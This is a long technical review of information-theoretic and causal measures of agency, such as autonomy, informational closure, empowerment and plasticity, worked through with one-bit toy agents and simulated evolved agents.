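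A common statistical measure, the average causal effect, is the difference in the probability of Y = 1 between the two settings of the action, P(Y = 1 | do(A = 1)) − P(Y = 1 | do(A = 0)). It equals 1 in the copy world whatever the agent does, so it detects the influence available to the constant agent. But it equals 0 in the XOR world, because flipping A raises Y for one value of X and lowers it for the other.

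Available influence doesn't settle who deserves credit for an outcome. All four agents have 1 bit of it in the copy world, including the coin agent, which misses the goal half the time. Exercised influence doesn't settle it either. A dam keeper who leaves the gates shut all year exercises none, yet keeps the valley dry. Crediting the keeper requires comparing leaving the gates shut with something else the keeper might have done.

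### A network that predicts its own effects

The gap between exercised and available influence also appears when a learning system tries to recognise its own effects. In *From Prediction to Self*, Ye (2026) trained a small recurrent neural network, which carries an internal state from step to step, to predict a four-channel signal. The network's action altered one channel. Ye measured "agency gain", the error of a predictor that doesn't know the action minus the error of one that does. Under simplifying assumptions, agency gain approximates the conditional mutual information between the action and the next observation, given the network's state.

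Agency gain therefore depends on the action varying. When Ye trained the network to maximise this gain, the action became nearly constant, and access to the action increased the prediction error by 4.9% on average. The network had become like the constant agent in the copy world. Its action still affected the signal, but the predictor without access to the action could treat the effect as part of the background. A different method tried out several candidate actions and chose the one for which the two predictors' outputs differed most. This kept the action varying, and access to the action then reduced the error by 84.1%. Both figures are averages over five runs. Purely random actions gave a reduction of 98.8% in another run, so a large gain doesn't require a purpose behind the action.

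Ye also tested whether the network keeps a representation of its own action. In a control version, random noise with the same mean, variance and autocorrelation replaced the network's action. Ye trained both versions to represent whether an action was under way, then removed that training signal and ran them for another 5,000 steps. A simple classifier could still identify periods of action from the network's state with 94.9% accuracy in the original version, compared with 53.9% in the control. Guessing would give about 50%. Ye concludes that a network keeps a representation of its own action only if the representation helps it predict.

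Although the network predicted the effects of its actions, it did not reliably keep a detectable record of having acted. In the 50 steps after an action stopped, a classifier detected only 12.3% of the moments at which the network had recently acted. Giving the network a running average of its recent actions as an extra input raised this to 56.5%. Some improvement is expected, since the new input contains much of the information that the classifier was trained to detect.

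Most of Ye's results come from a single run on simple artificial signals, and the action was large compared with the signal it altered. The network also failed to identify which of two other possible sources had caused a change. Ye checked for causation by replacing the action with zero in the predictor's input while the real action still affected the signal. This test shows that the predictor relies on the action, but it doesn't show how the signal would have changed without the action. The largest increases in error on this test, about 140-fold, came from a nearly constant action, and Ye dismisses them as an artefact.

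### Agent and environment as mutual disturbances

In *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation*, LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil treat agent and environment as two subsystems that disturb each other. They intervene on the system itself, in both directions, by flipping a bit in one subsystem with probability 1/2 and measuring how much the other's response reveals about whether the flip took place. Because the flip is random, no common cause can explain the link between flip and response.

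They tried this on a ring of 210 cells, with ten cells designated as the agent and the rest as its environment, and each group updating by its own fixed rule. They tested 2,000 pairs of rules from 16 starting configurations each, and tracked each disturbance for 32 steps. They measured how much of it passed outwards from the agent, how much passed inwards, and how much the agent retained while the environment ran as if undisturbed. They then calculated a score by multiplying retention by the difference between outward and inward transmission. Outward transmission was greater in 36% of pairs, inward transmission was greater in 45%, and the remaining 19% scored zero, so designating cells as the agent evidently doesn't make them the main source of influence.

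Flipping one bit at a time also misses synergy. If a response is the XOR of two random flips, neither flip alone shares any information with it, although together they determine it. The ring of cells had no task, so the experiment could not show whether any of the exchange was useful.

Usefulness can be studied with a separate controller whose response has to match a random binary challenge. Information passes from the challenge to a sensor, then to an action, then to the response. If the response is wrong with probability ε, where ε is below 1/2, each link must carry at least 1 − h(ε) bits, where h(ε) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability ε. A controller that succeeds 78.8% of the time therefore needs at least 0.25 bits at every link. The proof assumes that the challenge is unpredictable and cannot reach the response by another route.

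The amount of causal information that a controller's links carry doesn't determine how often it succeeds. In one study, two controllers had the same noise in their sensors, internal channels and actuators, but one of them reversed every action. Each link carried the same amount of causal information in both controllers, yet one succeeded 78.8% of the time and the other 21.2%.

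## How much of a system's behaviour is determined from within?

The causal measures in the previous section mostly concern an agent's effect on its environment. One can also ask how far a system determines its own next state. A leaf blowing about a yard may move as much as a mouse, but the wind determines where the leaf goes next, while the mouse's next move depends partly on what it was already doing. In *Autonomy*, Bertschinger, Olbrich and colleagues (2008) proposed measuring a system's contribution to its own next state in bits. They noted that quantitative measures of autonomy were surprisingly rare, given how many disciplines rely on the concept.

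### Two measures of autonomy

Let S be the system's present state, S′ its next state and E the history of the environment over the last m steps. The two measures are

Aₘ = I(S′;S | E)

A* = I(S′;S)

The subscript in Aₘ and the star in A* distinguish these measures from the action variable A. Under Aₘ, everything that the environment's history predicts about the system's next state counts as the environment's contribution, and only what the system's own state adds to that prediction counts as the system's. A* leaves out the environment and counts everything that the system's own state predicts about its next state as the system's contribution.

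Aₘ works well when the system cannot affect its environment. Suppose a flower opens in daylight and closes in the dark, and someone checks it every noon and midnight. Each observation predicts the next, so A* is 1 bit. But the sun's position predicts the flower's state just as well, so Aₘ is 0. This is correct because the flower doesn't affect the sun.

A* is the better measure when the system fully controls its environment. In the copy world, the alternating agent picks 0, 1, 0, 1 and the outcome Y records every bit. Anyone who knows the last Y can predict the agent's next bit, so Aₘ is 0, even though the agent alone decides the sequence. A* is 1 bit, which is correct. In the drain world, Y is always 0 and carries no information about the agent, so both measures are 1 bit. The agent works the same way in both worlds, and Aₘ differs only because the copy world records the agent's actions.

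### Independence without randomness

Aₘ is the difference between two uncertainties:

Aₘ = H(S′ | E) − H(S′ | S, E)

H(S′ | E) is the uncertainty about the system's next state given the environment's history. Biehl and Polani connected this quantity, called non-heteronomy, with their definition of action. It is zero if the environment fixes what the system does, and at most log₂ n bits if the system could continue in n ways.

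H(S′ | S, E), the uncertainty that remains once the system's own state is also known, is low if the system determines itself and high if it behaves randomly. A system therefore needs both non-heteronomy and self-determination to score well. Biehl's definition of action uses only non-heteronomy and leaves self-determination to the choice of which patterns count as entities.

The table gives the values in bits for the four agents. The environment's history here includes every past outcome and every X up to and including the one the agent is about to respond to.

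| Agent and world | Non-heteronomy, H(S′ given E) | Remaining uncertainty, H(S′ given S and E) | Aₘ | A* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, any world | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin, any world | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reflex, any world | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alternating, drain | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Alternating, copy or XOR | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The coin agent's next bit doesn't depend on the environment or on its own past, so the two terms cancel. Aₘ therefore excludes the random events that Biehl and Polani's definition counts as actions. The constant agent also scores 0, because its behaviour never varies and so there is nothing to predict.

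The reflex agent scores 0 on both measures, but it is the only agent that always reaches the goal in the XOR world. It succeeds because X determines its bit, and this dependence also makes it heteronomous. The alternating agent in the drain world has the highest possible autonomy for a one-bit system but has no effect on anything. An agent can therefore have either autonomy or control without the other.

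The alternating agent's score in the XOR world also depends on what the observer records. An observer who records both X and Y can work out the agent's bit, so Aₘ is zero. An observer who recorded only X, or only Y, would learn nothing about the bit and calculate an Aₘ of 1.

### When influence runs both ways

Neither measure is reliable when an agent both influences its environment and responds to it, as most agents do. For example, a version of the alternating agent with no memory of its own could look at the last Y and pick the opposite. In the copy world, it produces the same record as the ordinary alternating agent, and both have an A* of 1 and an Aₘ of 0, even though the ordinary agent follows its own memory and the memoryless one follows a mark in its environment. Ay, Bertschinger and colleagues, in a 2006 working paper on the same proposal, describe the general problem as one of responsibility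 for observed effects.

Bertschinger and his co-authors resolve the ambiguity with a causal measure, which requires knowing how the system and its environment interact. Albantakis (2021) explains in *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata* that the causal version of A* sets the system's state from outside, using each value as often as it normally occurs. This is Ay and Polani's information flow, applied to a system's effect on itself. Flipping the alternating agent's memory of its last bit also flips its next bit, so its causal autonomy is 1 bit. If the forgetful agent's last bit is flipped after the environment has recorded it, the agent still reads the old Y, so its next bit stays the same and its causal autonomy is 0.

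Synergy remains a problem even for the causal version. Suppose a lamp has a button that switches it between on and off, and someone presses the button at random half the time. The lamp's present state alone doesn't help predict its next state, so A* is 0. But for someone who knows about the presses, the present state determines the next one, so Aₘ is 1 bit. Intervening gives the same values, 0 if we set only the lamp's state and leave the presses random, and 1 bit if we set both. Bertschinger and colleagues conclude that one cannot attribute causation to the system or the environment alone in such cases.

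### Informational closure

The difference between A* and Aₘ has a meaning of its own, which Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014) derive in *The Information Theory of Individuality*. They start with the information that the system and its environment together provide about the system's next state, and divide it in two ways:

I(S, E;S′) = I(S;S′) + I(E;S′ | S)

I(S, E;S′) = I(E;S′) + I(S;S′ | E)

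The right-hand sides must be equal. Since I(S;S′) is A* and I(S;S′ | E) is Aₘ, rearranging gives

A* − Aₘ = I(E;S′) − I(E;S′ | S)

The last term is the information that enters the system from its environment and that the system's own state didn't already provide. A system is informationally closed if this term is zero. A stone in a locked safe is trivially closed, because nothing outside the safe helps predict its state. Closure is non-trivial when the environment helps predict the system's next state, but the system's present state already contains all of that information. The difference A* − Aₘ is therefore called non-trivial informational closure, or NTIC.

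A system can be informationally closed without being causally independent of its environment. Sunlight causes all of the flower's movements, but the flower is perfectly closed, with an NTIC of 1 bit, because its present state already predicts everything the sun will do to it. The alternating agent in the copy world also has an NTIC of 1 bit, but because it determines its environment. According to Albantakis, NTIC is meant to capture how well a system models its environment. Yet both of these systems score highly without having anything one would normally call a model.

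In terms of partial information decomposition, conditioning on the environment removes the redundant information and adds the synergy. NTIC is therefore redundancy minus synergy, which is −1 bit for the lamp. Krakauer and colleagues expect NTIC to be high where individuals and their environment have "complex synergistic relationships", as in a colony of organisms, but synergy lowers NTIC in their formula. They also use these quantities to look for the boundaries of individuals.

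### Gliders, membranes and prediction errors

Bertschinger and his co-authors came to question the distinction between system and environment that they had started from. To explore the problem further, they evaluated their measure on simple automata, an agent moving through space, gliders in the Game of Life and a simulation of a self-producing system. The simulation, which Varela, Maturana and Uribe published in 1974, has particles on a grid that form a membrane and repair it when it breaks.

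The measure needs a variable for the system's state at each step, but a glider moves across the board. A variable for a fixed group of cells describes the glider only while it passes through them, so the variable has to follow the glider instead. On an otherwise empty board, the glider cycles through four shapes. If the observer doesn't know which shape comes first, each shape gives log₂ 4 = 2 bits of information about the next and the empty cells around the glider give none, so Aₘ and A* are both 2 bits. A dial that clicks through four positions would have the same score, so a high value is no evidence that a system has goals or maintains itself.

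Applying these measures to continuous data, such as brain recordings, requires estimating many probabilities. *Measuring autonomy and emergence via Granger causality* (Seth, 2010) proposed a more practical version called G-autonomy. It measures how much a variable's own past improves a statistical prediction of its future, compared with a prediction from the past of external variables alone. In a simulation of predators and prey, evolutionary adaptation could increase G-autonomy.

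Granger causality, the method behind G-autonomy, compares predictions in the same way to test whether one variable influences another. Barnett, Barrett and Seth link it to the information measures in *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables*. By the same reasoning, G-autonomy for Gaussian variables amounts to a rescaled Aₘ, so it has the same weakness when the environment records what the system does. In a paper on Granger causality between groups of variables, Barrett, Barnett and Seth (2010) also argue for reformulating G-autonomy.

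### Ninety-seven agents that complete the same paths

Albantakis studied whether two agents that do a task equally well but work differently inside are equally autonomous. The study used simulated agents that follow a path across a grid. A small network controls each agent, with sensors, three motor units and up to four hidden units between them. Every unit is either on or off and follows a deterministic rule. The rules and wiring evolved through mutation and selection, so successful agents could have very different networks.

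The agents' sensors showed whether they were on the path, off it or at a turn, and a symbol at each turn indicated left or right. There were three tasks, with 50 independent evolutionary runs for each. In the simplest task, one symbol always meant left and the other always meant right. In the other two, one with two symbols and one with four, the meanings changed from trial to trial, so the agent had to discover and remember them.

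| Task | Runs | Final agents that completed every path | Observed autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed symbols | 50 | 50 | Near 0 bits |
| Two changing symbols | 50 | 31 | About 1 bit |
| Four changing symbols | 50 | 16 | About 1 bit |

Albantakis analysed the 97 successful agents, all of which also completed two new paths. She calculated Aₘ using the last four sensor readings in place of the environment's history. Because the networks are deterministic, an agent's sensors and its own state together determine its next state. The self-determination term is therefore always zero, and Aₘ measures only non-heteronomy.

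Using sensor readings in place of the environment also changes what Aₘ measures. The sensor version measures how much of an agent's behaviour its recent sensor readings don't explain, and it does not count traces that the agent leaves but cannot sense. If the alternating agent in the copy world could sense only X, for example, it would score 1 bit instead of 0, because its readings wouldn't show the trace it leaves in Y.

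Observed autonomy hardly varied among agents on the same task. For the task with two changing symbols, Albantakis suggests that the single bit is the agent's memory of which symbol means right. No agent on the four-symbol task used both of the sensors needed to tell all four symbols apart, which may explain why that task did not require more than one bit. Two of the 16 agents used neither sensor and managed without the symbols.

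The agents got this bit from their environment by learning what the symbols meant. Albantakis points out that Aₘ might therefore fall to zero if the history went back further. Similarly, suppose a person avoids a path because a wasp stung them there last summer. If we know only their past week, the detour seems to come from within, but if we know their past year, the sting explains it. Bertschinger (2009), in a research report also titled *Autonomy*, likewise found that autonomy and memory are closely related.

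With a long enough history, Aₘ may capture only random noise that arose inside the system. The alternating agent's 1 bit in the drain world, for example, is the memory of a random starting bit. Albantakis argues that memory should still count towards autonomy, because it frees a system from its immediate surroundings. This seems right for most purposes, but it makes the length of the history part of the definition of autonomy, and the measure doesn't determine that length.

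### Same success, different mechanisms

Albantakis also calculated a causal version of Aₘ, by putting each network into all of its possible states equally often and seeing what followed. This version varied widely among agents on the same task, but was still higher for the two tasks that required memory. Across all 97 agents, it correlated with observed autonomy at 0.70. Since observed autonomy hardly varied within a task, most of this correlation must come from differences between tasks. The correlation is therefore weak evidence that the two measures would agree about which of two agents on the same task is more autonomous.

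A* depended on the agents' networks as well as on the task. On every task, A* was highest in networks whose hidden units influenced each other in loops. But the correlation between A* and the entropy of the network's states was 0.99, so A* mostly reflected how varied those states were.

Albantakis concludes that how a system does something matters for its autonomy, and that two systems with equivalent behaviour can differ greatly in autonomy. The second claim follows from the definition of the causal measure, but the experiment doesn't demonstrate it directly. Agents that complete the same paths need not take the same steps, and some apparently made up for a lack of memory by taking extra steps. Some of the variation in causal autonomy may therefore reflect differences in behaviour.

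Another part of the variation may come from states that the agents never enter. The original causal measure weights each state by how often it occurs, whereas Albantakis weighted all states equally to remove the environment's influence. With equal weighting, two agents could go through the same states during the task and still receive different scores because their networks would behave differently in states that never arise. The choice of weighting is the same as the choice between exercised and available influence. The original weighting is better for finding out what produced an agent's actual behaviour, and equal weighting is better for describing what its mechanism could do.

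### Was this action caused from within?

The measures so far are averages over many steps, and they concern the system's whole state. In *When is an action caused from within?*, Juel, Comolatti and colleagues (2019) instead ask what caused one particular action. They use a theory of actual causation, the causation of a specific event, such as a particular fire rather than fires in general.

Suppose a simulated agent moves only if it sees a block and remembers that the block is small. To find the cause of an action, one first treats all four combinations of seeing and remembering as equally likely. An earlier condition can be a cause only if it is more probable given the action than it was under this initial assumption. In simple cases, the strength of the cause is the logarithm of the ratio of the condition's probability given the action to its initial probability.

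The agent moves only if it has seen a block and remembers that it was small, so these two conditions together are the cause. One is external and the other internal, so half of the causal strength counts as coming from within. Now suppose the agent sees a block, has no memory of a small one and stays still. Three of the four combinations lead to staying still, and two of those three lack the memory. Staying still therefore raises the probability of having no memory from 1/2 to 2/3, which gives a causal strength of log₂(4/3) = 0.42 bits. It lowers the probability that the agent saw a block from 1/2 to 1/3, so seeing the block is not part of the cause and the action is caused entirely from within.

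Juel and his co-authors applied the method to agents that evolved to catch some falling blocks and avoid others by moving left or right along the bottom of a grid. In the baseline task, agents with two sensors had to catch blocks one unit wide and avoid blocks three units wide. A second group had the same task but only one sensor. A third group had two sensors and the harder task of catching blocks one or four units wide and avoiding those two or three units wide. Each group had 50 separately evolved populations. 49 of the baseline populations and 48 of the hard-task populations reached at least 80% success, but only 11 of the one-sensor populations did.

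The internal share of the direct causes was highest for the successful agents with one sensor. Agents on the hard task had about the same internal share as the baseline agents, although more units contributed to each cause. Juel and colleagues also traced the causes of those causes back as many as 15 steps. These chains went back further in both of the more difficult conditions, which they attribute to the greater need for memory, but only the agents with one sensor had a higher internal share than the baseline agents.

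The result for one sensor suggests that a higher internal share doesn't always mean a more capable agent. The agents with one sensor relied more on their hidden units because they could see less. Similarly, a person crossing a familiar room in the dark relies more on memory than they would with the lights on, but doesn't cross it any better.

When Albantakis applied a similar measure to her 97 agents, it didn't correlate with any of the other measures of autonomy. One likely reason is that it concerns only the motor units. Hidden units can strongly influence each other without much affecting the agent's movements, and a single remembered bit can decide every move in a network that does little else. Albantakis found both kinds of mismatch. One agent had low causal autonomy but a high internal share in the causes of its actions, while another had intermediate causal autonomy and a low internal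 share. She therefore treats self-determination, closure and the internal causation of actions as separate aspects of autonomy.

The one-bit agents show the same separation. The alternating agent's last bit fully causes its next bit, so its actions come entirely from within, even in the copy world, where Aₘ is 0. The reflex agent's bits come entirely from X. The constant agent's actions have no cause by this method, because its bit is always 0 and therefore doesn't make any earlier condition more probable. As with Aₘ and A*, the only agent that controls the XOR world scores zero.

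Juel and his co-authors acknowledge that they decided in advance which units made up the agent. Philosophers also dispute whether the cause of a cause is always a cause of the final event, so the early events in the longer chains may not be causes of the final one.

### Systems that change their own rules

A system could also count as self-determining if it changes the rule by which it responds. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) divide systems into three classes on this basis in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*.

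- Class I systems have no memory, and their output simply follows their present input, apart from scaling and noise.
- Class II systems have an internal state, so past inputs affect their response, but the rule itself is fixed.
- Class III systems change their rule in response to their own earlier outputs.

In symbols, a Class III system produces an output Rₜ by applying a rule Tₜ to its input, and then a further rule G produces the next version of Tₜ:

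Tₜ₊₁ = G(Tₜ, Rₜ)

Kagan et al. argue that only Class III systems can be agents, though being one isn't enough. They want to test for agency by examining a system's mechanism, because behaviour alone can mislead. For example, a good poker player may lose through bad luck, and a system may act like an agent without being one.

The simulations covered one system from each class. The Class I system was a switch that alternated between two levels of amplification. The Class II system was a memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltages it has received. The Class III system was a memristor that also slowly adjusted its own sensitivity and baseline. Plotted against an oscillating input, the switch's output formed two straight lines. The ordinary memristor's output formed a loop that it retraced on every cycle, which is a sign of memory. The adaptive memristor's loop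 gradually shifted and changed shape.

The boundary between Class II and Class III depends on what counts as part of the rule. The adaptive memristor's sensitivity changes over time according to fixed equations. If sensitivity counts as another internal state, the whole device follows a fixed rule and belongs to Class II. Kagan and colleagues treat the ordinary memristor this way. Its resistance changes with its past inputs, but they count the variable behind the resistance as a state and describe the rule as fixed. The drifting loop shows that something inside the adaptive device is changing slowly, but not whether it is a state or part of the rule.

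Thermostats are hard to place for a similar reason. Kagan and his co-authors put classical on/off thermostats in Class I but "bang-bang" thermostats in Class II, although "bang-bang" is an engineering term for on/off control. The thermostat in their simulation switches according to an external schedule regardless of its input, so it doesn't regulate anything.

It is also doubtful that agency requires a changing rule. This requirement would exclude all four one-bit agents, since none of them changes its rule. That may be right for such simple systems, but the requirement would also exclude a chess program that searches for winning moves with fixed code, even though such a program can adapt its play to each opponent's moves throughout a game.

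## How much can an agent change what happens next?

In the drain world, the alternating agent has the highest autonomy possible for a one-bit system, yet it cannot change the outcome. Empowerment measures this missing ability as the most information an agent could send through its actions into its later observations. Klyubin and colleagues proposed the measure in 2005 as a guide to behaviour that would suit any animal or robot, whatever its body or task. They wanted a single quantity to capture what money, high status among chimpanzees and mobility in the board game Othello have in common, which is that each gives whoever has it more options.

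### From channel capacity to empowerment

Empowerment comes from the theory of communication. A sender puts a signal A into a channel, and a receiver gets a signal Y, which may differ from A because of noise. The probabilities P(Y | A) describe the channel. The mutual information between A and Y also depends on how often the sender uses each signal. The channel capacity is the highest mutual information that any choice of these frequencies, p(a), can produce:

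C = max I(A;Y), over all p(a)

Suppose a lamp has a remote control with an "on" and an "off" button, and one press in ten has the opposite effect. Someone who presses the two buttons equally often sends 0.53 bits per press, which is the capacity. Someone who only presses "on" sends 0 bits, but the capacity is still 0.53 bits because it depends on the remote control and the lamp, not on the person's habits.

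In the case of empowerment, the agent is both sender and receiver. The signal is a series of n actions, A₁ to Aₙ, and the agent receives it as Oₙ, its observation after the last action:

Empowerment = max I(A₁, …, Aₙ; Oₙ), over all p(a₁, …, aₙ)

Unlike mutual information, capacity is directional, because the calculation replaces the agent's own policy with every possible way of choosing the actions. The actions then depend on nothing else, so no common cause can link them to the outcome.

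This works only if P(Y | A) describes what happens when someone sets A. If the environment copied X into Y, we would estimate a capacity of 1 bit from the reflex agent's record, even though the agent has no influence on Y. *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours* (Capdepuy, 2010) therefore defines the channel in terms of interventions, as if the agent chose its actions with a "free will" independent of everything that came before.

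### Counting reachable futures

Klyubin and his co-authors tested the measure on an infinite grid. At each step, an agent can move to one of the four neighbouring cells or stay put, and its sensor reports its position. Since nothing is random, its empowerment is the logarithm of the number of cells it can reach in n steps:

log₂(2n² + 2n + 1)

This gives log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits for one step and log₂ 61 = 5.93 bits for five. The 3,125 sequences of five actions lead to only 61 different cells, and sequences that end in the same cell count as one option.

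A box that cannot move lowers the agent's five-step empowerment nearby, to as little as 5.86 bits. It blocks up to three of the 61 cells the agent could otherwise reach: the one it occupies and two behind it that take more than five steps to reach by going around. If the agent can push the box and see where it goes, empowerment is higher near the box, reaching 7.79 bits, because the agent can produce about 221 combinations of its own position and the box's.

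If the agent can push the box but not see it, empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere. The agent affects the box just as much, but its sensor doesn't register the effect. Capdepuy proves that empowerment over one step cannot exceed the capacity of either channel, from action to environment or from environment to sensor. By this measure, someone who leaves money to a charity in their will has no influence over how the charity spends it, because they won't be alive to observe the spending. Klyubin and colleagues suggest treating death as a state in which all actions have the same effect, so an agent that seeks empowerment would avoid predators.

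In the one-bit worlds, an agent's empowerment over one step depends on the world and on what the agent can observe, but not on which bits it tends to pick. Empowerment is 0 in the drain world and 1 bit in the copy world. In the XOR world, it is 1 bit if the agent observes X and 0 if it doesn't, because the agent needs X to work out what its bit contributed. Capdepuy shows this for an XOR gate.

Knowing its situation also helps an agent in less extreme cases. Capdepuy considers a corridor of three cells in which an agent can move left, move right or stay. Its empowerment is 1.58 bits in the middle and 1 bit at either end, where a wall blocks one of its moves. If the agent is equally likely to be at either end and doesn't know which, its empowerment is only 0.58 bits. It can raise this to 1 bit by moving left twice, because it then knows it is at the left-hand end.

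### What an agent could do and what it would do

Empowerment measures how much influence an agent could have, not how much it exerts. The calculation allows the agent any pattern of actions, including patterns it would never choose. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, call this the "free choice assumption". Their example is a footballer who could send the ball in many directions but, in front of an open goal, will only shoot.

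The influence an agent has can differ from the influence it believes it has. For example, a pedestrian who presses a disconnected button at a crossing has no influence over the signal, but may believe they have a full bit of influence.

The main example is a T-shaped maze with cheese in one arm and an electric shock in the other. An agent can go left, go right or visit a cue that shows where the cheese is, and it cannot leave an arm once it enters. At the start, left and right are equally likely to lead to cheese, so they have the same expected results. The agent therefore has only two distinguishable options, an arm or the cue, and its empowerment is 1 bit. Empowerment falls to 0 once the agent enters an arm, and rises to log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits if it visits the cue first, because its three actions then lead to three different observations.

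Wilson and colleagues interpret these values as low, intermediate and high agency. But the agent's preferences and way of making decisions stay the same throughout. The values differ because of where it is and what it knows, so they describe its situation more than the kind of system it is. They also depend on what counts as an observation. In a standard version of the maze where the agent also observes its position, its empowerment starts at the maximum.

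Counting only the actions the agent would choose doesn't solve the problem. Wilson and his co-authors point out that an agent that loves cheese would then have an empowerment of 0, because it always visits the cue and then goes to the cheese. The free choice assumption avoids this result but removes any reference to what the agent wants.

### Two tests that should give zero

Empowerment also takes the action variable as given. Tsiokos guards against mistakes about this variable with two null tests, which are cases where empowerment should be zero. One is the toy world described earlier, in which the state keeps changing but only one action is available. It tests whether changes in the state are being mistaken for the agent's control over it. Empowerment is zero in this world because a channel with one possible input cannot transmit information, however much its output varies.

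The other is the world with an outside schedule, which guards against mistaking outside structure for the agent's choice. A modeller who enters the schedule as the action gets 1 bit, and one who treats it as part of the environment gets 0. The arithmetic is correct in both cases. The 1 bit is wrong only because the agent doesn't set the schedule, which the modeller has to know in advance.

Even with the right action variable, the result depends on which action sequences count as available and how long they are. Tsiokos includes only sequences whose total cost fits the agent's initial budget. In one experiment, an agent moved around a ring in two versions of a world that differed only in whether a move's effect depended on its timing. Median empowerment over one step was 1.05 bits in both. Over two steps, it was 1.66 bits where timing mattered and 1.12 bits where it didn't, because the order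 of the moves gave the agent extra options.

### Agents that respond to what they see

An agent in the grid world chooses all its actions in advance, which engineers call open-loop control. Most agents are closed-loop, meaning that they observe the result of one action before choosing the next. For these agents, mutual information overstates their influence because it also includes the influence of their observations on their actions. If a parrot repeats everything its owner says and the owner ignores it, the two sequences of words share a lot of information, but none of it passes from parrot to owner.

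The information theorist James Massey introduced a measure for such cases in 1990, called directed information. Let A(a:b) stand for the actions from step a to step b, and O(a:b) for the observations over the same steps, with each action coming just before the observation of the same number. The directed information from actions to observations over n steps is

I(A(1:n) → O(1:n)) = Σ I(A(1:i); Oᵢ | O(1:i−1)), for i from 1 to n

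Each term is the information that the actions so far add about the new observation when the earlier observations are already known. The sum of these terms is close to Schreiber's transfer entropy, except that it includes the current action and covers every step.

Directed information obeys a conservation law. The mutual information between the action and observation sequences equals the directed information from actions to observations plus the directed information from earlier observations to later actions. In the parrot's case, one of these terms is zero, so the other equals the mutual information.

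Capdepuy uses directed information to extend empowerment to closed-loop agents, comparing policies that can respond to what the agent has just observed rather than fixed sequences of actions. Such feedback can increase capacity only if the environment has memory, so that what the agent learns at one step is still useful at the next.

### Plasticity

Directed information in Massey's form covers two sequences of equal length that start at the beginning of time. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, generalise it to any two windows, such as the effect of this week's actions on next month's observations:

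I(A(a:b) → O(c:d)) = Σ I(A(a:min(b,i)); Oᵢ | A(1:a−1), O(1:i−1)), for i from max(a,c) to d

The formula conditions on the actions before the window so that it doesn't count their influence. Abel and his co-authors prove that the conservation law still holds, provided the mutual information on the other side of the equation is also conditioned on what came before the two windows.

They then define plasticity, which measures how strongly an agent's observations can influence its actions. It is the same quantity in the opposite direction:

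Plasticity = max I(O(a:b) → A(c:d)), over a chosen set of environments

An agent that ignores its observations, such as the constant, coin or alternating agent, has zero plasticity in every environment, however varied its behaviour. The reflex agent has a plasticity of 1 bit per step because it copies X, which is random.

In this framework, agents and environments are formally the same kind of object, since each is a rule that turns the history so far into the next symbol. Each one's actions are the other's observations, so an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and its empowerment equals its environment's plasticity. Abel and colleagues illustrate this with two poker players, Alice and Bob. If Alice has more chips, she can make more bets, which gives her more influence over Bob and gives Bob more to respond to.

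Abel and his co-authors state that their definition of empowerment agrees with the original for open-loop agents, but theirs includes all the observations along the way, whereas the original includes only the last. On the empty grid, each of the 3,125 sequences of five actions traces a different path, so counting whole paths gives log₂ 3,125 = 11.61 bits instead of 5.93.

### A limit on the total

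The conservation law implies a trade-off. For a particular agent in a particular environment, and for the same two windows, empowerment and plasticity add up to the information that the actions and observations share. This cannot exceed what either sequence can hold. If there are two possible actions and two possible observations, the total is at most 1 bit per step. (The published formula counts the steps in a window as b − a, which is one too few.)

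Abel and his co-authors illustrate the trade-off with a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a lever and a light. In the leftmost room, a hidden coin toss decides whether the light is on and the lever does nothing, so the mouse can learn about the coin but not affect the light. In the rightmost room, the lever controls the light completely, so the mouse learns nothing about the coin. In the rooms between, the light depends partly on the coin and partly on the lever.

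The theorem limits the total, so more of one doesn't always mean less of the other. An agent that does nothing and notices nothing could increase both. An agent can also spend one period learning and the next acting, because the limit applies only within the same pair of time windows.

### Is an agent whatever has both?

Abel and colleagues speculate that an input-output system is an agent if and only if its empowerment and plasticity are both above zero. They leave a full analysis for later work, but we can try the idea on the one-bit agents. The result depends on whether empowerment means the agent's influence under its actual policy or under the best policy. The table gives both values, in bits per step, for agents that observe X before acting and Y afterwards.

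| Agent | Plasticity | Own empowerment in copy or XOR | Available empowerment in copy or XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Coin | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Reflex | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Alternating | 0 | 0 after the first step | 1 |

If empowerment means an agent's own influence, none of the four agents has it in any world. Every deterministic agent, including the reflex agent, lacks it because its observations already determine its actions.

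Plasticity has the same problem. Abel and his co-authors note that every agent has zero plasticity in a deterministic environment, because an environment that couldn't have been otherwise gives the agent no alternatives to react to. A driver on a familiar, empty road steers round each bend as it appears, but if the sequence of bends follows with certainty from the driver's earlier steering, the driver has no plasticity. The researchers suggest avoiding this result by measuring the effect on an agent's beliefs or memories instead of its actions.

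Available empowerment gives more sensible results. Only the reflex agent qualifies in the copy and XOR worlds, and none of the four agents qualifies in the drain world. The pairings that qualify are those in which the agent responds to its environment and the environment can respond to the agent.

However, the criterion doesn't distinguish the agent from its environment. Each side's plasticity is the other's empowerment, so whenever an agent has both, its environment does too. A sailor and the sea would both be agents, as would two buoys tugging at each other on a rope in choppy water. Barandiaran and his co-authors required an agent to be the active source of the exchange and to regulate it by norms of its own, and influence in both directions doesn't guarantee either. Nonzero plasticity and empowerment may well be necessary for agency, but they aren't sufficient.

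### Seeking plasticity

Lucas and Precup (2026), in *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, show how to find policies with high plasticity. A Bellman equation defines the value of a situation as an immediate reward plus the value of the situation that follows, discounted by a factor γ. Their reward is the information that the new state s′ provides about the agent's next action a′, given the previous state s and action a:

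V(s, a) = max E[ log (π(a′ | s, a, s′) / q(a′ | s, a)) + γV(s′, a′) ], over all policies π

Here E is the average over new states and actions, π is the policy, and q is the probability of a′ for someone who hasn't seen s′. The logarithm is large when seeing the new state makes the agent's action much more predictable. Lucas and Precup prove that repeatedly updating the values converges to a unique solution, and that there is always an optimal deterministic policy.

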